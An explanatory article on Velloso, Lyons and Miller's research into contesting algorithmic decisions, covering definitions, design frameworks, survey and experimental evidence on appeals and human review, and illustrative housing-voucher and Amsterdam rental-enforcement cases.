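# Eduardo Velloso's contestability research and accountable public-sector AI

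## Velloso's research and the competing meanings of contestability

Eduardo Velloso is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and experience computers. With Henrietta Lyons and Tim Miller, Velloso has studied how people can challenge the decisions that algorithms make about them. All three were at the University of Melbourne when the work began. Lyons, the lead author, has legal training and has worked in Australian government agencies, while Miller is known for research on what people expect from an explanation. Velloso also works on other topics, and the University of Melbourne's *Prof Eduardo Velloso* page lists 151 scholarly works, including recent ones on eye gaze, virtual reality and remote meetings. The three wrote *Designing for Contestation* for a workshop in November 2019, though the paper's own citation is dated 2021. Their next paper, *Conceptualising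 Contestability* (2021), is a journal article on the submissions that organisations and individuals made about Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. Further papers followed in 2022, 2023 and 2025, including experiments on the kind of review people want. By the 2025 paper, Velloso was at the University of Sydney and Miller at the University of Queensland.

In this research, an algorithmic decision is one made by a computer system or by a person relying on its output. The decision subject is the person whom the decision is about and who bears its effects. Public benefits are a growing source of such decisions. *Contestability on the Margins*, a research summary from Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, reports that US agencies and the World Bank are developing tools to allocate public housing, housing vouchers and climate-resilient homes. Suppose a woman applies for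 a housing voucher and a scoring system ranks her too low to receive one. The system takes off points for every change of address in the past two years, and its records show three for her.

### Explanation, recourse and redress

Contestability is the extent to which people can challenge and change a decision, or the system behind it. For the woman refused a voucher, it depends on a contestation process, meaning the steps from notice of the refusal, through a review, to an outcome.

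She would learn from an explanation why she didn't get the voucher. It might be a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the inputs would have produced a different result. For example, she would have got the voucher with one move instead of three. She needs something like this before she can object, but it doesn't give her anywhere to take the objection. Bellovin, Dempsey and colleagues, who ran a workshop on automated decisions in government, say that contestability requires meaningful explanations but is also more than explanation.

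Recourse has a narrower meaning in machine learning than in law. Berk Ustun and colleagues defined it as a person's ability to change a model's decision through "actionable input variables", and built a toolkit that lists the changes that would flip the result. For the applicant, the list's only entry would be to stay at the same address until the old moves drop out of the two-year window. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano pointed out that this assumes the decision was correct. If two of the three moves belong to somebody else with the same name, she needs the agency to fix its records, which is what Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call an appeal. Lyons and colleagues treat contestability as broader than recourse or appeal in this sense, because it also includes the avenues through which a person can choose to contest a decision and the way a reviewer then examines it. Usage varies,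 though, and the Australian government's discussion paper used "recourse mechanisms" for avenues of appeal, which is close to the opposite of Ustun's usage.

Redress is the remedy for a wrong. The applicant might get a new decision, a backdated voucher, or compensation for the rent she paid in the meantime. A system can offer contestability without redress, or redress without contestability. She could win her argument and receive nothing for the lost months, or the agency could quietly give her a voucher without anyone examining why the system refused her one.

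### Contestability for experts, contestation for decision subjects

When the three wrote their workshop paper, other researchers were already using "contestability" in a sense that would not have helped this applicant. Lyons and colleagues therefore separated two projects. "Designing for contestability" meant building a machine learning system that expert users can explore, question and correct, so that they make better decisions with it. "Designing for contestation" meant giving decision subjects the means to appeal. This does not require interactive features, and for some decisions, letting the subject interact with the system may be inappropriate. The subject needs enough information to mount a challenge and a working process for hearing it.

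Their example was Houston, where the school district used a statistical measure of student progress to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that they could not meaningfully challenge the terminations because the company behind the measure kept its code and methods secret. A better dashboard for the district's administrators would not have helped the teachers contest those decisions.

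In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan make a serious and detailed case for the expert-centred project. Their case study is the lawyer who uses predictive software to find relevant documents in litigation. They begin from Miller's review of more than 200 social-science articles, which found that human explanations are causal, contrastive (why this result and not that one?), selective and social. Predictive models fit this pattern badly. They work on correlations, and their internal logic may not be something a listener can understand. A model with 500 features cannot usefully report all of them, and the relevant few may differ from case to case. Contrastive explanations suit such models better than causal ones, but Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan still conclude that professionals need more than explanations and must be able to challenge a prediction while they are working with it.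 Contestable design builds this challenge into the system, which can then learn from the professional's objection, whereas an approach built on explanations leaves it to appeals and exception handling outside the system.

Lyons and colleagues treat appeal as the whole point of contestation, while Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan consider it the inferior substitute. Much of this disagreement disappears once one asks who is doing the contesting. A lawyer who uses the software every day can learn how it behaves, whereas a voucher applicant encounters the scoring system once, through a letter. The choice between these approaches still matters to an agency with a limited budget. If the agency gives its caseworkers an excellent interactive tool, it can truthfully describe the system as contestable while offering applicants no way to object.

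The distinction is also less clear than the 2019 wording suggests. *Shaping Our Tools* includes decision subjects among the people whose interests a contestable system should support, and it calls contestable design a research agenda rather than a set of settled techniques. Lyons, Velloso and Miller did not keep to their own terms in the 2021 article, where "contestability" means the ability to contest decisions, whoever contests them and by whatever route. Most later writers use the word this way.

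### Four accounts of who contests, what and when

Tad Hirsch and colleagues (2017) arrived at contestability by designing a machine learning system that evaluates how well psychotherapists deliver therapy. They worried that managers would use its scores as "a blunt assessment tool". As Lyons and colleagues summarise it, the team proposed four design strategies: make the model more accurate through testing; make it legible, with explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace each output back to its source; train the users; and monitor the system over time to expose systemic problems. Therapists can contest a rating and the reasoning behind it while using the system, ideally before anybody acts on the rating. They are both expert users and decision subjects, roles that the 2019 distinction separates. This dual role is a large part of why the design works for them, and a reason for caution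 about applying it where the two roles belong to different people.

Kristen Vaccaro and Karrie Karahalios approached contestability through appeals instead. In a 2017 workshop paper, they examined three settings where people can already seek review of a decision (courts, credit scoring and insurance claims) to learn what makes review possible and which problems would carry over to an algorithmic version. They claimed that people need to understand a decision, but that somebody also has to build a system to support appeals. In this view of contestability, the person subject to a decision contests the outcome after receiving it.

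Evidence from social media suggests that they were right to treat this as a design problem. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 platform users about content moderation. The 230 who had appealed reported being told they could appeal but not how, receiving no reply or resolution, and having no human to talk to. Another 245 had not appealed, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no answer. Although most of the platforms had an appeal button, it is hard to call their moderation decisions contestable.

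Two years later, Vaccaro and Karahalios joined Hirsch, Daniel Kluttz and Deirdre Mulligan to write *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems* (2019). They argued that designing for contestability can reveal the values embedded in a system, fit its design and use to their context, and build legitimacy with decision subjects. Their collaboration brought together the expert-centred and appeal-centred research, and their account is correspondingly broad. Both experts and subjects may contest decisions, and subjects may help construct the decision-making process as well as appeal against its results.

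Marco Almada (2019) argued that the right to contest certain automated decisions under the European Union's data protection law requires "contestability by design". At a minimum, users and third parties must be able to obtain human intervention in a given decision, with information about the decision and a clear way to challenge it. Almada considered it a partial failure to wait for an appeal, and the distinctive proposal is that a representative sample of the people with a stake in the system should help design it, so that they can detect risks before deployment and fewer decisions need to be contested. Future subjects and their representatives would then contest the design itself, including the choice of data and the way the model represents people. Lyons and colleagues agreed with Almada on this point, describing contestation as "the last line of defence".

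Kars Alfrink, a design researcher at TU Delft, and colleagues (2022) tried to gather all of this into one framework. They searched for articles and conference papers published from 2016 to 2021, picked out the passages that described something a builder or an organisation could act on, and sorted these into features of a system and practices for developing it. The five features are:

- **Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour.** A second automated system, outside the deciding organisation, might check each decision and send disagreements to a human.
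- **Interactive control over automated decisions.** Mainly for the officials in charge, who can correct or override a result or add context that the data lack.
- **Explanations of system behaviour.** These should cover the organisational and legal setting as well as the model, and should justify the decision as well as describe how it came about.
- **Human review and intervention requests.** Subjects, or others acting for them, can ask a person with authority to change the decision.
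- **Tools for scrutiny by subjects or third parties.** Documentation lets outsiders examine the whole system, separately from any one decision.

The six practices follow a system from conception to use:

- **Ex-ante safeguards**, such as impact assessments, certification and making contestability a condition of accepting the system.
- **Agonistic approaches to machine learning development.** "Agonistic" here means treating conflict between stakeholders as permanent and productive, so that developers keep arguing with affected people over how the model represents them.
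- **Quality assurance during development**, including bias tests and rounds of feedback before launch.
- **Quality assurance after deployment**, with monitoring for unfair effects and appeals fed back as signals about the process as a whole.
- **Risk mitigation strategies**, chiefly teaching users and subjects how the system works and where it fails.
- **Third-party oversight** by government agencies, civil society groups and other trusted outsiders.

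On this account, officials, subjects and third parties can all contest anything from a single output to the system's purpose, at any point in the system's life. This broad framework is a well-organised list of measures that researchers think would help. It rests on a small set of academic papers, and its authors acknowledge that many of those papers did not draw on tested interventions.

### A correct decision under an unjust rule

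Most of these mechanisms look adequate when the system has made a mistake. But suppose the voucher agency's records are right, and the applicant did move three times in two years because she was fleeing a violent partner. The system deducted the points its rule prescribes, so a reviewer who repeats the calculation will get the same answer. Her complaint is that the rule penalises people for escaping danger.

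Under recourse, all she can do is stay at her current address. Hirsch's strategies would help her more, but indirectly. A caseworker could trace the low score to the address deduction and record a disagreement, and if enough caseworkers did the same, monitoring might expose the pattern. This is a way to challenge the rule, but the caseworker controls it. The therapists could use it on their own behalf because they worked with the system themselves.

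Under an appeal system like the one Vaccaro and Karahalios had in mind, the outcome would depend on the permitted grounds, and she would lose if she could appeal only against errors. In 2019, Lyons and colleagues asked whether a person can contest only the output, or also the inputs, the training data, the decision rules and the process that produced the model. They listed this among the questions any designer must answer, but left it open. In the submissions they later analysed, some submitters wanted the decision rules included, while others warned that individuals would find such a case very difficult to make. A sympathetic reviewer with the power to decide afresh might grant her the voucher as an exception, but the next person who fled a violent home would still lose the points.

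Almada's participatory design would let people like her challenge the deduction before anyone lost a voucher because of it. If nobody challenged it at that stage, her remaining option is human intervention in her individual case, which has the same limitation.

Alfrink's framework gives her the most ways to contest the rule once it is in force. The agency would have to justify the deduction to her, not just restate it. She could use the scrutiny tools to examine the system as a whole, join with other applicants who had lost points in the same way, or ask an outside body to act. But the framework's documentation should show how the organisation's objectives lead, through requirements and specifications, to the code. If the address deduction is in the agency's written policy, the system will meet that standard. Feeding appeals back into development might lead to a change, but the decision would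 stay with the agency, and none of the eleven elements gives anybody the power to repeal the rule.

Part of the difficulty is that the people who run the system may not have chosen the rule. It could come from a legislature, a consultant or a software vendor's standard product. *From Stem to Stern* (2024), a workshop proposal, makes a related criticism that research on contestable AI still concentrates on designs and outputs within particular domains. It argues that people should be able to contest the whole value chain, meaning the succession of organisations and activities through which an AI system is created and put into use. This would at least move the applicant's argument to the point in the chain where somebody chose the rule.

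### Who takes part in the design

The objection to participatory design is that the people needed to prevent the address rule may not take part. It is often hard to identify the people a system will harm before it has harmed them, and random sampling does not solve this. If the rule harms one applicant in fifty, a randomly drawn panel of twenty has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. Those who are included may have less time, confidence or technical knowledge than the developers, and an agency can later cite the panel as proof that it consulted.

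The literature suggests some ways to represent the people a decision affects. Where direct participation is impractical, Almada would accept organisations that represent the affected groups. A refuge for victims of violence, for example, would probably have spotted the problem with the address rule at once. In *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), social media users who worked on their own designs with the researchers also wanted more representation, which could resemble jury duty or come from a standing board. Alfrink considers one-off consultation inadequate and calls for a continuing adversarial dialogue, with methods that make differences in power explicit. These proposals make it more likely that someone will speak for the applicant, but they don't guarantee it, and they don't give that person a vote.

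Alfrink's later work has moved towards public bodies, where this weakness matters most. A 2024 article with colleagues at Delft is motivated by the concern that algorithmic decisions in the public sector can undermine people's effective capacity to govern themselves. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) examine "civic AI", the systems that cities and governments use in services from benefits to parking fines. They argue that participation often amounts to "participation washing", superficial involvement without influence. They add that public bodies tend to treat residents as customers, and that much of the writing on the subject avoids the question of political power. Drawing on Renée Sieber and colleagues (2025), they describe a stronger form of participation, in which marginalised communities can investigate, contest, influence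 or even dismantle an AI system. The earlier accounts do not include the power to dismantle a system, which is the only one of these powers that would reliably remove the address rule.

Murray-Rust and colleagues make a more modest proposal, arguing that transparency is meaningful when it connects to people's lived experience, people can act on it, and it is technically feasible. Action includes contesting a decision directly and working with others to recognise that they belong to a group the system treats badly. This partly answers the objection about representation, because nobody has to predict who will be harmed. The applicant who was absent from the design panel could discover afterwards that others had lost points for the same reason, and they could press the agency together. Murray-Rust and colleagues present the idea as preliminary, and they quote the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's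 warning that "transparency has limited consequences when the choice is nil," which bears directly on public benefits. A shopper who dislikes what a company discloses can go elsewhere, but the voucher applicant has only one housing agency and can use what she learns about its rule only to challenge that agency.

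## What submissions and experiments show about the review people want

Nearly all of these accounts came from researchers. The Australian government gathered a wider range of views in April and May 2019 by inviting the public to respond to a discussion paper on AI ethics. The seventh of the paper's eight voluntary principles was contestability, meaning an efficient process for a person to "challenge the use or output of the algorithm". Lyons and colleagues analysed the responses in their 2021 article.

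The government received more than 130 written submissions and had permission to publish 116. Lyons read all 116, then searched them for words such as "contest", "appeal", "redress" and "compensation". Sixty-five submissions contained at least one of these words, and Lyons used the surrounding passages as data. Lyons labelled the passages, sorted the labels into themes and revised the themes along the way, a method known as reflexive thematic analysis. This method can show which positions people took, but not how common each one was. Lyons and colleagues mostly write "many" or "a couple" instead of giving counts.

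### What the submitters wanted

The first theme was disagreement about what contestability is. Some submitters treated it as a principle in its own right, and a couple tied it to democracy. Others considered it part of accountability or fairness, or a tool for achieving them. Lyons and colleagues point out that this disagreement has practical consequences. An organisation that sees contestability as one route to transparency could publish an explanation without offering an appeal.

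Submitters agreed more on the second theme, that contestability protects individuals from decision makers who have more power and information. Many wanted the law to enforce it, and many wanted redress as well as a hearing. But an appeal protects only the people who make one, and the consulting firm KPMG's Future AI Forum objected to leaving victims with the burden of appealing. Others noted that a person who sees only their own case will struggle to detect discrimination. They wanted audits, monitoring and independent oversight alongside appeals.

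The third theme was that contesting an algorithm's decision should work much like contesting a human's. For government decisions, the Law Council of Australia proposed an internal review, then an independent regulator, then judicial review, in which a court decides whether the decision was lawful. The radiologists' professional college wanted existing health bodies to keep handling complaints about medical care. Only a few submitters, including the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, considered building a way to challenge decisions into the system itself. Most pictured an appeal after the decision, and a number insisted on a human reviewer.

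They left the main policy questions open:

- **What can people contest?** Submitters wanted to cover decisions with a "significant" impact, but it was unclear who would judge significance. Many also wanted to go beyond the output, to the training data, the decision rules or the way an organisation uses the system.
- **Who can contest?** Suggestions included class actions and representatives acting for somebody else. Victoria's information commissioner would have included people whom an algorithm might affect in the future.
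- **Who is accountable?** It could be the developer, the designer or the organisation that uses the system.
- **Who reviews?** The original organisation can reverse its own decision most easily, though Adobe warned that this would burden small businesses. Courts are independent but slow and expensive.

In an article for general readers in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, the researchers also raised the voucher applicant's problem of how to contest a decision when the algorithm has correctly followed its rules.

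Lyons and colleagues had doubts about the submitters' preferred solution. Existing review processes were developed to catch human errors, and few submitters asked whether they would suit algorithmic errors. Perhaps these processes are the best available, or perhaps people preferred what they already knew or could not imagine an alternative. The consultation may also have influenced submitters. Its discussion paper had already suggested avenues for appeal, so those who pictured one were partly repeating the government's idea.

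The article borrows the term "humanity-fetishism" for the belief that human decision makers are unique and special. Only a few submitters mentioned that human reviewers have their own biases, cost more and take longer, or may not keep up with a system that makes decisions in bulk. When an agency promises human review without giving details, it is also unclear what the reviewer will do. They might check the input data, examine how the algorithm works, or make a new decision. If they make a new decision, it must also be settled which rules apply and whether they may use the information the algorithm had.

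The sample is also a poor guide to what decision subjects want. Most submissions came from academics and the private sector, and Lyons and colleagues warn that the sample leaves out many of the people algorithmic decisions are most likely to harm.

### Measuring preferences between reviews

If you ask people whether they want a human reviewer, a quick answer and a chance to explain themselves, they'll probably say yes to all three. In a choice-based conjoint experiment, participants have to trade these off by choosing between options whose features vary at random. The researchers then work out how much each feature changes the choices.

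In an invented example, people choose between two ways of reviewing a rejected loan application. In each option, the reviewer is a human or an algorithm, and the review takes one day or three weeks. Suppose people choose an option 60% of the time when it has a human reviewer and 40% of the time when it has an algorithm, a difference of 20 percentage points. Suppose they also choose one-day reviews 65% of the time and three-week reviews 35% of the time, a difference of 30 points. These people prefer human review, but if the two effects simply add up, they would still choose a one-day review by an algorithm over a three-week review by a human about 60% of the time.

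These figures are averages, so they do not show what a majority wants. A minority with a very strong preference for humans could account for much of the 20 points even if most people were nearly indifferent.

Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso used this method in *What's the Appeal?* (2022), varying the reviewer, the review process and the time it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a timely outcome. However, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, summarise the result as showing that rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of the review than to the reviewer's identity. On that reading, an agency that hires human reviewers but makes people wait months for them is prioritising the less important feature.

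In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) next examined why people want a human reviewer. They proposed that decision subjects want control over the process because it improves their chance of a favourable outcome, and expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In the online study, people who scored higher on Desire for Control, a measure of how much someone wants to control events in their own life, preferred human review more strongly. Interaction with the reviewer also mattered, because it lets people influence the reviewer and because it ensures understanding.

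The first result fits the theory but doesn't establish it, because people who want more control may differ in other ways that also make them prefer humans. Even if the theory is right, it only describes what people expect from a reviewer, and human reviewers might in fact be quite hard to influence.

### Whether people value appeals only for correcting errors

If people want a review to get a better result, they should want it more when the system makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,919 US job seekers, who each made eight choices between two AI hiring systems. The systems varied in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, human re-review after a rejection, or an independent bias audit. For example, one choice was between an AI that decided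 alone and wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and a human who took suggestions from an AI and wrongly rejected 30%.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
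| Human re-review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People valued having a human involved in the decision about as much as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. The value they placed on an appeal hardly changed with the error rate, and a statistical test showed that any change was within three percentage points in either direction. If people valued appeals only for the errors they correct, then on the simplest assumptions an appeal should be worth about three times as much at a 30% error rate as at 10%. People also did not want human involvement more as errors rose. It was worth 28.5 points at the lowest error rate and 23.9 at the highest, although that drop did not hold up under a different statistical model.

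The job seekers may have valued the appeal partly for its own sake, as a sign of respect or standing. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. People were told only that re-review was available, and they may have doubted that it would work in a company whose system made so many mistakes. Their lower confidence in the appeal could then have offset their greater need for it. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals in them took no time or effort. Job seekers can apply elsewhere, so the pattern may not hold for somebody who depends on a single housing agency.

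### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people judge a system fair, which is different from whether they prefer it to another. The study asked 267 people about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Some participants read that the system was fully automated, and others that a bank employee checked its low-confidence decisions. Some also saw an explanation of the decision. The appeal process had three versions, two of which drew on the 2022 study of review processes. In one, Kim could object and supply new information, which the same system would re-evaluate. In another, Kim could ask a different human to make a completely new decision from the original information. The third offered no appeal.

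The appeals strongly affected how fair people thought the procedure was, accounting for about 14% of the variation in their ratings once the other factors were set aside. Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect. The two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly either, so most of the benefit seems to come from having an appeal at all. The one sign of a preference for the human reviewer came from an exploratory analysis, in which people rated that version as more ethical.

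Neither appeal convinced people that Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 with new information and −0.65 with a human reviewer. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero. The largest improvement was in whether people thought Kim could get the decision corrected, which is nearly the same question as whether an appeal exists. Participants rated someone else's treatment and did not have to write an appeal or wait for an answer.

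In a 2020 experiment on contesting Facebook's content moderation, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios found that none of their appeal designs improved people's perceptions of fairness, accountability, trustworthiness or control compared with having no appeal. People who wrote appeals often went beyond the particular decision and objected to the use of automation, the system's inconsistency or the purpose of moderating content. An ordinary appeal can't resolve those complaints. Yurrita and colleagues found a similar range of complaints in a preliminary study. Of 58 people, 28 wanted to contest the factors behind a loan decision or their weights, and ten wanted to contest the use of AI.

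The two experiments differ in setting and design, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. People may think better of an appeal when they read that it exists than when they have to use it. If so, studies that only describe a review will overstate how satisfied decision subjects will be.

### Preference for humans and accuracy of humans

The preference for humans is less general than the Australian submissions suggest. For *Worse Than Human?* (2022), Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch surveyed people about whether a human or an algorithm should make decisions ranging from a small coffee-shop gift certificate to a traffic fine. They concluded that consumers are surprisingly receptive to algorithms, especially when these offer a practical advantage. In their summary for Brookings, *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, they report that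 52.2% chose the algorithm. This near-even split is weak evidence that people prefer algorithms, but it is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to them.

A 2025 study by Gabi Schaap and colleagues found little default aversion. Schaap argues on AIhub, a website about AI research, that earlier studies often compared humans and computers unfairly, for example by offering a choice between an empathetic doctor and a robot that is good at calculation. When Schaap's team described humans and computers in the same way, people chose whichever gave them better results or more control.

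These findings mostly concern who makes the initial decision, so they are compatible with a preference for human review. Somebody might choose an algorithm to assess a loan application because it is fast, and still want a human to review a rejection. Control also comes up in both lines of research. If people choose humans because humans offer more control, an algorithmic review that let them correct the record and argue their case might lose less support than the submissions imply.

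These findings don't show that human reviewers make better decisions. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predict how well American high school students would do in a maths test. For each block of five students, participants chose whether to receive estimates from an algorithm or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, and the other could adjust it. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust the estimate, and that share was seven percentage points higher when they could.

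Participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to change the estimates with the largest errors than those with smaller ones, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. They earned more for accurate predictions, so a lack of incentive alone does not explain this. The vast majority still believed that a human should almost always monitor algorithmic decisions.

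Officials handling real cases also tend to follow the algorithm. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites evidence that people using RisCanvi, a Catalan system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time. Such high agreement is not reassuring, because only about 18% of the prisoners the system flags as likely to reoffend do.

This kind of monitoring differs from hearing an appeal. The participants in Zurich had no expertise, no feedback and no information that the algorithm lacked. A reviewer on appeal knows that somebody disputes the decision and may have new evidence from that person. Predicting students' performance is closer to making the first decision in university admissions, the setting of Lyons, Miller and Velloso's 2025 experiment, than to hearing a rejected applicant's appeal. The accuracy results are therefore a good reason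 to distrust routine human sign-off, but they don't show how well human reviewers handle contested cases. Finding out would require comparing human and algorithmic reviews of the same appeals against an independent judgement of the right answer.

### From preferring a human to requiring one

If the 2023 theory is right, people prefer human review partly because they expect to influence the reviewer, and that influence can make decisions better or worse. The voucher applicant who moved to escape a violent partner might persuade a reviewer to consider that fact, which the scoring system ignores, and so get a better decision. But the same reviewer might also respond to confidence, fluent English or persistence. If two applicants have equally good cases, an easily influenced reviewer will favor the one who presents hers better, and when vouchers are scarce the other may lose hers. Each applicant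 can reasonably want a reviewer she can sway, but that may not be the best system for all of them, so people's preference for human review is not enough reason for the law to require it.

One reply is that participation matters even when it doesn't improve the decision. Wang and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which people felt a process was fairer when they had a say, even if it came too late to change anything. The steady value of appeals in Wang and colleagues' own experiment also suggests this. But if people feel better after a hearing that could not have helped them, an agency can improve its fairness ratings by holding hearings and ignoring what people say. Perceived fairness is worth measuring, but it can't be the only test of a review.

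The argument that human review upholds dignity does not depend on how people feel afterwards. One Australian submitter claimed that everybody has a right to a final determination by a person, and Lyons and colleagues accept that human review is arguably a way to uphold dignity. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study in four countries, people saw algorithmic decisions as less flexible and compassionate. On the dignity view, a person who loses her home is owed an answer from somebody who can understand what that means, even if an algorithm would be right slightly more often. How much accuracy to give up for this is a moral question that a conjoint experiment can't settle. Giving up accuracy also harms other people, since a less accurate review will wrongly turn some of them away.

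The arguments from participation and dignity support different requirements. An agency could satisfy much of the argument from participation with a caseworker who listens to the applicant, adds her evidence to the file and sends it to the most accurate reviewer, human or not. The argument from dignity requires the person who listens to have the authority and time to change the decision. An official who approves 97 of every 100 results would meet a legal requirement for human review while giving the applicant very little participation or dignity.

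## What a person must be told in order to challenge a decision

A reviewer with the authority to change a decision still needs a reason to change it, and the person who asked for the review usually has to supply that reason. Drawing on the Australian submissions, Lyons and colleagues' 2021 article says that people must know that somebody has made a decision about them and that they can contest it. They then need information about the decision to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile and to find grounds for it. Opaque systems give them too little of this information. Lyons and colleagues conclude that contestability requires an explanation, which makes explainability an "enabler" of it.

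Most of this is hard to dispute, but the step from information to explanation is weaker than the others. A person can also get grounds for a challenge from their own records, from other people in the same position or from an auditor. If the housing agency has confused the voucher applicant with somebody else, she needs to know that it counted three moves, but she can prove that she moved only once without understanding the scoring system.

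Lyons and colleagues caution that explaining how a system reached a result is different from justifying the result, and that an agency and a decision subject may disagree about what would justify it. Current technical methods also produce thin explanations, and a person who has nothing else can argue only about what those explanations contain. Counterfactual explanations, for example, are unlikely to be enough for a court case. Lyons and colleagues had been more hopeful in their 2019 workshop paper, which suggested that counterfactuals could give people valuable information without opening the "black box". Their final caution is that an organisation can choose the content and wording of an explanation so that fewer people appeal.

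### A household flagged for illegal holiday rental

Suppose the city of Amsterdam writes to a couple, accusing them of illegally letting their flat to tourists and warning that they could face a penalty of up to €21,750. Their visitors with suitcases were actually relatives.

The couple are invented, but the city planned such a system in 2019. It had not deployed the system by January 2024. When a neighbour or a rental platform reports an address, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) estimates the probability that the home is being let illegally. It uses records about the residents, the building and earlier housing cases. Officials then decide whether to investigate.

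A counterfactual explanation might tell the couple that the system would have rated their address as low-risk if the person who reported it had given a name. They could use this in some challenges but not in others:

| Ground of challenge | What the couple need | What the counterfactual gives them |
|---|---|---|
| They did not let the flat | The dates of the alleged letting and the evidence for it | Nothing |
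| The data are wrong | The values recorded for their address, and their sources | One value, which may well be correct |
| The rule is wrong | The city's reasons for treating anonymous reports as more suspicious, and how often such reports turn out to be false | The fact that anonymity made the difference |
| The city misused the system | Whether an official investigated or simply relied on the score | Nothing |

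The counterfactual doesn't give them recourse either, because they can't choose who reports them. An organisation could also use counterfactuals to discourage appeals without lying. Several different changes would usually have reversed the result, and the city could pick the least provocative one. A couple told that a smaller floor area would have lowered their score are less likely to object than a couple told that their street raised it.

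### What 21 potential decision subjects asked for

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues put this case to 21 people who had rented out their own homes for short stays. They chose equal numbers with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. Each person read a news item about the system, then a warning letter, and finally an information sheet based on Amsterdam's public register of algorithms. The sheet described the system's purpose, data and model, and listed what had raised the risk score. The street added 3.87, the anonymous report 2.5 and the floor area 0.63.

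Every participant first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they could not learn this from the list of weights. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. Participants wanted a reason that connected their conduct to a regulation, along with the evidence, so that they could fix the problem or show that there wasn't one. This supports Lyons and colleagues' distinction between explanation and justification.

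Participants' interest in the system itself depended on the situation and on how much they knew about AI. Some began to question the system only when they imagined that they had never rented out the property, because they would then find it hard to prove their innocence. Those who knew little about AI mostly did not care how the model worked, because they did not see how they could use the information. Those who knew more asked about the data because they were thinking about bias and privacy. Only people with experience in AI fairness wanted to examine the model and how it was developed.

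A city should still disclose the technical details, because an adviser or a group would need them even though most individuals would skip them. Many participants wanted help from a third party with legal and technical knowledge, and they thought a challenge to the system would work better if the people it had flagged acted together. Yurrita and colleagues suggest layered explanations, with the most relevant information first and more available on request.

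Participants also resented having to do this work at all. They agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One suggested the city contact people and discuss the reasons for the flag before issuing any warning.

All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and none was facing a real penalty. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, yet some raised concerns about the system only after reading it. What people want to contest therefore depends partly on what they have been told. An agency that discloses little may receive few objections to its system and wrongly conclude that people are content with it.

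### Evidence that could overturn a decision

If explanations of the model are not enough, an agency needs to know what else to provide. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, answer this by defining what it means for a decision to be wrong. Applied to the couple, let *y* be 1 if they let the flat illegally and 0 if they did not. The city can't observe *y*, so it relies on features *x*, such as the street and floor area, and flags an address when the probability of illegal letting exceeds a threshold τ. There are then three decisions to compare:

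- **The normatively correct decision** matches the facts: flag if *y* = 1.
- **The epistemically correct decision** is the best one the features allow: flag if *p*(*x*) > τ, where *p* is the true probability.
- **The actual decision** uses the model's estimate and the values in the city's records: flag if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ.

The decision can be mistaken because the records are inaccurate or the model's risk estimate is wrong. Even with perfect records and a perfect model, the city will sometimes flag innocent people whose features happen to look suspicious.

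Counterfactual explanations do little to expose these errors. Suppose the couple learn that the system would not have flagged an otherwise identical household reported by a named neighbour. They object that the city should treat the two households alike. If they are right, the system is wrong about one of the households, but its mistake may be that it failed to flag the other one. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other common methods. LIME estimates whether each feature pushes the prediction up or down near a particular case, and Anchors finds conditions that are enough to determine the result. Even when the user's intuition is right, these methods can show only that the model makes errors somewhere near the case, as most models do.

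Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would give the city reason to reverse its decision. One is disagreement between equally good models, known as predictive multiplicity. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting point, and different choices would have produced different models that perform about as well. Suppose the city trains 100 such models, and 70 flag the couple while 30 do not. At least 30 of the models are wrong, whichever answer is right. If the city's own model is in effect a random pick from such a set, and the records are accurate, it had at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this couple.

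This minimum is the smaller of the two shares, so it can't exceed 50%. Disagreement between models therefore can't by itself show that a flag is more likely to be wrong than right. Disagreement matters most when the city should be fairly sure before acting, such as when it imposes a large penalty.

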